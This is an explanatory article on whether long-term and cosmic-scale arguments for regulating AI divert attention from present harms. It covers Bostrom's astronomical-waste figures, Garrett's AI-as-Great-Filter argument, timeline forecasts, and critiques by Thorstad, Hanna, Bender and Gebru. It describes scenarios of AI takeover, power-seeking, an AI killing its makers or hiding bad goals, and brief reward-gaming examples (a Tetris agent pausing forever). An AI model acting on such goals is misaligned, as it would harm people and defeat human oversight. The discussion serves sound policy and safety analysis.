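# Long-term and cosmic-scale framings of AI regulation, and whether they divert attention from present harms

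## What "long-term" and "present" mean in the dispute over AI risk

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) give two broad kinds of reason. Some point to present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, surveillance and lost work. Others point to what far more capable systems could do, up to causing human extinction. A few in this second group measure that loss by the lives that might otherwise fill many galaxies over billions of years. Critics say that worrying on this scale draws attention, money and law away from people whom AI is hurting now.

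A biased hiring tool is an example of a present harm. An employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on past decisions by the employer's managers, who favoured men, so it ranks women below men with the same qualifications, and rejected applicants don't find out why.

The other concern depends on a longer chain of events. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. She expects that the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". This is one version of what people in the field call loss of control.

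Loss of control is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Many who worry about such risks hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Worrying about existential risk doesn't require longtermism, because someone who cares only about people alive today also has reason to want to prevent their extinction. A cosmic-scale framing goes further than both by basing the case for action on the number of lives or the value possible over astronomical time and space.

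Long-run risks are a wider category that covers severe harms people expect from more capable AI and harms whose effects would last for generations. These harms may begin soon. The distraction claim is that concern for long-run risks reduces what governments and others do about present harms. The claim is true only if there is displacement, meaning that concern for long-run risks causes an actual fall in the attention, money or law devoted to present harms. There can also be complementarity, the opposite effect, in which work on one kind of risk makes work on the other easier or more effective.

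### How the dispute took shape

The cosmic-scale argument owes much to *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives humanity stands to lose. The essay was not mainly about AI, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* was about AI systems that far exceed human ability. By 2016 critics were responding in print. The scholar Kate Crawford called worries about such systems a distraction from the problems AI was already causing. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI being close.

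In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Critics objected that it diverted attention from existing harms. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By November 2026 some of the people most worried about AI wanted frontier development paused. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, called for a pause until the safety and security of AI are in much better shape.

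### Five questions under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the terms conflated when the harm begins, how capable the AI must be, how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, how certain it is, and how long its effects last. A single author could switch between these meanings. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. On those definitions an issue can be both, as job loss probably is.

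Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions in place of the two labels:

- capabilities: current systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further ahead
- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: impacts of any size, or mainly the very large ones

Each dimension is a sliding scale. The "impacts" dimension covers both when a harm starts and how long it lasts. Keeping these apart helps in an argument about regulation, since a harm can start this year and last a century.

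The table below lists four harms that come up in the dispute, with a column for each of the five questions. The entries are judgements, and a well-informed reader might change several of them.

| Harm | When it begins | How capable the AI must be | How severe | How certain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Already | Systems in use | Lost income for individuals; large in total if many employers buy the same tool | High, because an auditor with the data can test for it | Years, or generations if it entrenches inequality |
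| AI-assisted pathogen | Possibly soon | Current or somewhat better models, plus a person with the intent and a laboratory | Up to millions of deaths; extinction at the very worst | Experts disagree | Years for an outbreak; permanent for the dead and in the worst case for everyone |
| Mass job loss | Within a few years or over decades | Anything from better office software to systems that match top experts | Very many people, mostly through lost income | Experts disagree on scale and speed | A working life or longer |
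| Loss of control | From 2027 on the shortest forecasts; never, on some views | Probably well beyond today's systems | Up to extinction or permanent loss of human power | Low, with no past cases to count | Permanent in the worst case |

The pathogen is the hardest case to classify as either long-term or present. It could come early and might need no great advance in AI, yet people call it "long-term" because it could kill so many. The hiring tool could also have long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and they suspect that sorting everything into two camps had led researchers to neglect such questions. They say most of their own work concerns the lasting effects of systems that already exist or will exist fairly soon.

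Legal tools differ in whether they take account of when a harm would occur. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies to a model. It sorts models by a rough proxy for capability, regardless of the date of any harm. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces a future cost or benefit when comparing it with one today, so it depends on dates and durations. A lawmaker who asks for "long-term" AI policy therefore leaves it unclear which kind of tool is wanted.

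The two camps are hardest to reconcile on the question of certainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between extreme problems and well-understood ones may be a central cause of the divide, and they quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a later survey, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in late 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier.

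A number like that is less solid than it looks. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two researchers in AI as Normal Technology, argues that no validated model or method supports such estimates, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation it can defend. This is a good objection to basing a law on the 10% figure but a weaker reason to do nothing, and the essay concedes that by the time concrete evidence exists, it may be too late.

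Two people could also agree on every cell of the table and still want different laws. Someone who thinks society should help its worst-off members first will probably choose work on fairness whatever the odds of catastrophe, while someone who thinks we owe as much to future people as to the living will give the last column far more weight. Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish these moral disagreements from factual ones, such as how fast AI will improve. They conclude that the quarrel over dates between Etzioni and Bostrom's defenders obscured a disagreement about whether work done today on superhuman AI is important and has any chance of helping.

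### When advanced AI might arrive

In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described "long-term" issues as ones that tend to arise far in the future. According to Mother Jones, the people who most fear rogue superintelligence once expected it in perhaps a decade and now expect it in the next few years, which makes "long-term" an odd name for their concern. Christiano, speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months there will be a disaster with very many deaths or the government will be overthrown, though he is an outlier even among people worried about AI.

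Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of reaching this milestone by mid-2028, and Eli Lifland gave even odds by mid-2030. Two months later, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050.

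These are forecasts of different things. The institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) summarises the survey's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across the great majority of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An automated coder only has to replace one occupation, well enough to satisfy one company. The panel's median year also leaves out every future in which AGI fails to arrive this century, so it falls earlier than an unconditional median would.

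Wording alone can move such dates by decades. When AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2042, compared with 2098 when it asked about the automation of every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

The AI Futures forecasts have since moved closer. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain (the multiplier minus one) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would amount to an automated coder. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of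 spring 2028. If the true speedup was only 1.2-fold, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thought biased downward, the date slips by about a year. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose to use alone over the world's best human research team working without AI. This is a harder milestone than the coder in their April forecast, so their views have shifted by more than the dates suggest. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

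The biggest reason was a METR report published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI released richer data the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks its AI can reliably finish grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts imply. Even thezvi, who thinks the shorter dates are directionally correct, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat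 under 50%.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such systems are much closer to what the institute means by AGI, so the two groups also disagree, by a couple of decades, about when they will arrive.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is some reason to discount the slower group's 2050 figure, though forecasters who underestimate next year's systems could still be right about when AI will do most office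 work.

The November dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a law that slowed it significantly would make them wrong. Legislators who must act before anyone knows which forecast is more accurate can attach a review clause, which requires a legislature or regulator to re-examine a rule by a set date.

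## From the size of the cosmic future to a case for regulating AI

Two arguments for controlling AI begin with astronomy. Bostrom's starts from the number of people who could live if humanity spread through space, and the astronomer Michael Garrett's starts from the failure to find intelligent life elsewhere. Neither argument depends much on whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2050.

### Bostrom's count of future people

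Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. His larger estimate assumes that future people could be computer simulations whose experiences are like ours. It uses three rough numbers:

- stars in the supercluster: 10¹³
- computing power that very advanced technology could get from one star: 10⁴² operations per second
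- processing power of a human brain: 10¹⁷ operations per second

Multiplying the first two figures gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second, and dividing that by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

The smaller estimate counts only biological humans. With 10 billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and a second's delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom adds that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

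Bostrom argues that the size of the cosmic future is a reason to put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses part of that future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose, at the low end, that the usable future is one billion years long. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1% of it, and so, on average, does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. He therefore claims that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

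On the same assumptions, pausing AI for ten years rather than 10 million would lose one part in 100 million of the future, so the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in 100 million. Almost any law that someone sincerely expects to reduce that risk would meet this threshold.

The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, and it depends on an ethics that adds up wellbeing across people without steeply discounting wellbeing in the far future. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, does this, but other views can support the argument too. Someone who values friendship or beauty can also think that a galaxy full of it is better than a planet full of it.

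This supports regulating AI only if AI threatens human survival and a given law would reduce that threat without raising another existential risk by as much. The count is also a problem because Bostrom's larger estimate consists entirely of simulated minds. If AI systems killed everyone and then filled the supercluster with happy minds of their own, the number of lives might be the same. Anyone who would still call that a catastrophe is relying on something besides the number of lives.

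### Garrett's argument from the silent sky

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, tries to explain the Fermi paradox. Much astronomical evidence suggests that the universe is hospitable to intelligent life, yet 60 years of searching have found no radio transmissions, laser pulses or waste heat from other civilisations. One proposed explanation is the economist Robin Hanson's Great Filter, a barrier that almost no life gets past on its way from simple cells to an advanced civilisation. According to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), such a barrier would have to work with near certainty throughout the universe. It could come early, if life hardly ever starts, or late, if technical civilisations soon die out.

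Garrett proposes that AI is the filter. Rival groups would turn AI into weapons before it became superintelligent, and automated decisions could then escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligent AI might later see its makers as a nuisance and release a lethal virus. A species with settlements on several planets could survive a disaster on one. But superintelligence could be a few decades away, whereas a self-sustaining settlement off Earth may take many decades or centuries. Garrett expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order, so the typical civilisation would face the danger while still on one planet.

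He connects this to the silence through the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals at a given time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets in each such system. Their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three are the fractions of those planets on which life starts, becomes intelligent and develops advanced technology. Garrett uses an optimistic value of 0.1 for their product. L is the number of years for which a civilisation keeps transmitting, so N is about 0.01 × L.

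On these figures, one new radio-using civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, which fits the lack of detected signals. Garrett based that lifespan on his assumption that disaster strikes after AI becomes widespread and before a civilisation settles a second planet, not on the lack of signals.

He argues that if humanity is on the same path, it has a century or two at most, so governments should urgently adopt strict global rules on AI and speed up the settlement of other planets. But he also says that regulating AI will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", which is hard to reconcile with his call for strict rules. If AI destroyed nearly every civilisation that built it, some of them presumably saw the danger and passed laws that didn't save them. A filter that strong would be a reason to expect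 ordinary regulation to fail.

### Whether the silence is evidence about AI

Other values in the Drake equation explain the silence equally well. Garrett notes that biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the three terms about life. If the right figure is 0.0001, each civilisation could last 100,000 years and the galaxy would still have only one at a time. The searches are also weak. Garrett says radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and today's large telescopes see too little of the sky at once to have much chance of finding a handful of transmitters.

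The bigger difficulty is that the AI could outlive its makers. Garrett grants that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. An AI that killed its makers with a virus would have millions of years to travel, and if this happened often, we might expect to see the machines. To explain the silence, the disaster has to destroy the AI as well, as a nuclear war might, and Garrett does refer to the demise of both in the paper's conclusion.

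A surviving AI might also stay at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that expansion into space reflects a human desire for prestige, which a rational AI would lack. The paper argues in response that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that an AI wanting to preserve life or knowledge would have reason to send out at least some quiet probes. We might never notice such probes. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) gives another reason we might not detect a civilisation, which is that accelerating technology shortens the period in which searches like ours could find it.

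| What usually happens | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Technical civilisations hardly ever arise | Silence |
| A war fought with AI destroys the makers and their machines | Silence |
| AI replaces its makers and spreads conspicuously | Signs of machines around many stars |
| AI replaces its makers and stays quiet | Silence |
| Civilisations control their AI and spread conspicuously | Signs of civilisations around many stars |
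| Civilisations control their AI and stay quiet | Silence |

The silence is evidence against the third and fifth rows but barely helps distinguish among the others. One of those two rows is the loud version of an AI takeover, so the silence is, if anything, slight evidence that takeovers by expansionist AI are uncommon. There may also be no single barrier. *Fermi and Lotka* suggests that advanced life is rare because the universe is dangerous in many ways and few species survive them all.

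Garrett's case for regulation therefore has to rest on his claims about automated weapons and uncontrollable AI, which would be just as worrying if we had detected radio signals from many other civilizations.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

This doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on aliens. But the argument has other problems, which Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes easier to see by treating risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value exposed to it, times the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. He says that in the extinction argument, the exposure is every human life from the disaster until the sun burns out.

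If 10 billion people live in each coming century and the sun lasts another five billion years, the number of future people at stake is roughly 60 million times the number alive today. Two people could then disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely the hazard is, and both would still conclude that it outweighs nearly everything else.

The same exposure multiplies every hazard that could cause extinction, so it can't show that AI deserves more attention than the others. Benthall, who favours AI regulation, points out that in many scenarios the direct cause of death is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. If AI only speeds up the creation of a virus that somebody would have made anyway, a government that took extinction seriously would also fund public health and make people liable for creating such viruses. Benthall thinks the real fear is that AI will do what people otherwise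 couldn't, or will itself dominate humanity. Whether AI could do either depends on biology, supply chains and human resilience, and he doesn't think people who test language models can settle the question.

Large stakes also make very small probabilities look important. Bostrom's smaller estimate, 10²³ people alive at a time, amounts to about 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. A policy with a one in 10²⁰ chance of securing those lives would save 10 billion on average, more than everyone now alive. But nobody can distinguish a one in 10²⁰ chance from no chance at all, and anyone promoting a policy could claim that it has such a chance.

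*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that longtermists don't need such tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This is a fair answer for a large government, which might change the odds noticeably. It is less helpful to someone defending a single clause of a bill, because that defense depends on how much the clause changes the odds.

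A related objection is that nobody knows how a law passed today will affect people a million years from now. This objection has a fairly good answer when the law is meant to prevent extinction, because we don't need to know in detail how those people would live, only that they would exist and that their lives would probably be worth having.

That answer supports the goal better than it supports any particular law. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It could move AI work to less scrupulous countries or into the military. It could come too early, so that people see it as pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ends. If cutting risk by one in 100 million is enough to justify a ten-year pause, an equally small increase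 is enough to reject it, and no one can forecast a law's effects that precisely.

### People who may never exist

Some philosophers think possible future lives shouldn't be counted at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that one can deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, and cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who hold, roughly, that creating happy people doesn't make the world better. On this view, a future without humanity wouldn't harm the people who would have lived in it, because no one is worse off for never having existed.

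Bostrom had addressed a version of this in 2003. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would still take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He considered this roughly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that on such a view preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

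Most people seem to fall somewhere in between. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people therefore care about future generations when reminded of them, but that is far from agreeing that the interests of unborn people should outweigh those of the living by a trillion to one.

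### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter, but still thinks the stakes are much smaller than longtermists say. In *High risk, low reward* he argues that the more dangerous you think the world is, the less you should expect to gain from reducing existential risk. Preventing one disaster still leaves humanity exposed to later ones, and if disasters are frequent, humanity probably won't survive much longer anyway.

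In a simple model, if humanity survives the present danger, it faces the same risk of extinction in every later year, and each year it survives is worth the same. The expected length of its future after the danger is then one divided by the yearly risk. Cutting the present risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 1% of that length to humanity's expected future.

| Extinction risk after the present danger | Expected length of the future | What a one-point cut adds |
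|---|---|---|
| 20% a century | 500 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| One in a billion a year | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's 10 million years is in the bottom row. Someone who thinks that humanity has a one in five chance of dying out every century should use the top row, where the same achievement adds five years. At that rate, the chance of lasting even another 10,000 years is about one in five billion, which weakens the objection that later years might be worth far more than this one if people have filled the galaxy by then.

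The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *high risk low reward*, Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports this, and so concludes that reducing the risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so". In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) goes further and argues that correcting three common errors in these calculations might threaten the case for working on existential risk at all.

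The optimists' best argument here is Bostrom's suggestion that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, which would make the following centuries safer. This is possible, but it is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist, and the bottom row applies only if the risk falls to one in a billion a year and stays there.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes the risk figures instead. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the 0.1% a year used by his colleague Nicholas Stern is at least ten times too high. Using a tenth of Stern's figure moves us from the second row to the third and makes a one-point cut ten times as valuable. That is a big change for a cost-benefit analyst, but the result is still 100,000 times smaller than Bostrom's number.

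### Whether AI would take over

Thorstad also challenges the premise that AI is an existential danger. Many people accept this premise because of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Such systems might end up taking power from humans.

Thorstad objects that this conflates power being useful to an AI with the AI being willing to seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore has to show that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

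The experimental evidence doesn't show that. Shulman and Thornley describe one system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that was trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the system still went right. Thorstad replies that cases like these mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

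A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave, and Thorstad accepts that a system with bad goals might hide them. He has shown that a leading argument for expecting an AI takeover is incomplete. That should lower our estimate of the risk, but not to anywhere near the one in 100 million at which Bostrom's test would stop mattering.

### A case that counts only living people

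Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the cosmic argument is the wrong way to persuade them because it would also justify extreme policies. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use in areas such as road safety.

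Their estimate of the danger starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

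They next suppose that a package of measures lowers the risk over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth to the United States:

1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. With 330 million Americans, the package saves at least 181,500 of their lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
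3. The spending comes first and the benefit up to ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year brings the value down to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion.

The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations and everyone outside the United States are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, they estimate benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

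The argument's weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which no one has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That is easy to accept if the risk over the decade is 1.85%, because the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of that risk. But it would have to remove more than half if the true risk were a tenth as large.

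AI is also a small part of the package, which totals about $320 billion. Around $300 billion of that is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. By the same method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone only modestly worried about AI could agree to that. But the $10 billion is mostly for research and designing policies. A law that held AI back would also delay or prevent cures and other benefits, a loss that Shulman and Thornley mention but don't put a dollar value on.

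Shulman and Thornley leave some room for concern about the distant future. Refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild after a catastrophe do little for most people alive today, so they fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to contribute $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could properly spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to raise that willingness by persuasion, and shouldn't press governments to go beyond it.

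### What Bostrom found when he left out the cosmos

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom estimates the benefits lost by delaying superintelligence. He sets future generations aside and asks only when superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. They die at a rate of 170,000 a day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

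The simplest model compares building advanced AI now with never building it. The model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and about 1,400 years with it, because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

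This number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and there the threshold drops to 33%.

A second model lets people wait while research makes AI safer. The best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the chance of catastrophe if they launch today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, it is more than nine years.

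Under the 2003 argument, with a future of a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than one in a billion. In the new model, with a 20% risk, another year's delay has to cut the risk by about two percentage points. The required reduction is about 20 million times as large, mainly because the 2003 argument counts everyone who might ever live, while the new model counts only people alive today.

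Bostrom doesn't present this as his overall view. In a note to readers, he says he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of future generations too, but left that analysis out for length. If pressed for practical advice, he would recommend moving quickly towards advanced AI and being ready to pause briefly just before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

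The models' results are also more sensitive to their assumptions than the headline suggests. With a 50% risk and no progress on safety, the best choice in the simple timing model is to launch at once, but if future years of life are discounted at 3%, the best choice is never to launch. The assumed gain in lifespan matters as much. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the same model is eight months if superintelligence would add 1,360 years of life, but nearly 11 years if it would add 20. So a person who cares only about people alive today could still support a decade-long pause, provided they doubt that AI is about to cure ageing.

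## The argument that long-run concerns are a distraction

People who argue for AI safety solely for the sake of those alive today still want governments to spend time and money on disasters that haven't happened. Critics respond that this diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming, because regulators and researchers have only so much of it.

### The critics' case

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender list harms that AI already causes. These include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Yet when AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023, they made voluntary commitments to curb "the most significant sources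 of AI risks", a phrase Hanna and Bender read as hinting at the apocalypse.

They think regulators neglect present harms because AI labs publish reports that overstate what their systems can do, and people who fear extinction then cite those reports and draw regulators' attention to extinction scenarios. One of their examples is a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in the output of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Another is OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, which outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI wouldn't describe the data.

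Talk of powerful machines can also shift blame away from the companies that build them, even though someone defamed by a chatbot can try to sue the company but not the machine. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023) published a reply by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Bender and two others. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make the machine seem responsible for what it does, when the people who build it should be.

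In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) reports that they compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes that the editors also complained that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to build AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

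Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024, arguing that dreams of a cosmic future helped cause the present harms. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the drive to build AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they also argue nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Companies that build such systems can still call themselves AI safety organisations and so avoid answering for unsafe products.

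The weakest part of this argument is the intellectual lineage it traces. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and the label covers both people who want to halt AGI and people who want it as soon as possible. The point about testing is stronger, and an engineer could accept it without having any view on eugenics.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the most careful version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-run risks seriously, and they grant that work on present and long-run risks could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down once people compare the two by expected value, because even a 1% chance of affecting almost endless future generations then outweighs anything that affects only people alive now. The calculation handles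 rights especially badly, because on many moral views no benefit to others, however large, can make up for violating someone's basic rights, and expected value can't represent that.

This is a fair description of the cosmic-scale framing, but it doesn't fit people who worry about extinction for the sake of people alive today. Even longtermists may have more room to address present harms than Loi and his co-authors allow. In one of their own examples, human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats. If that chain is as plausible as they think, a longtermist has a strong reason to protect human rights today. Loi and his co-authors suspect that longtermists undervalue such chains because the chains are hard to model, but they accept that showing this would take empirical research.

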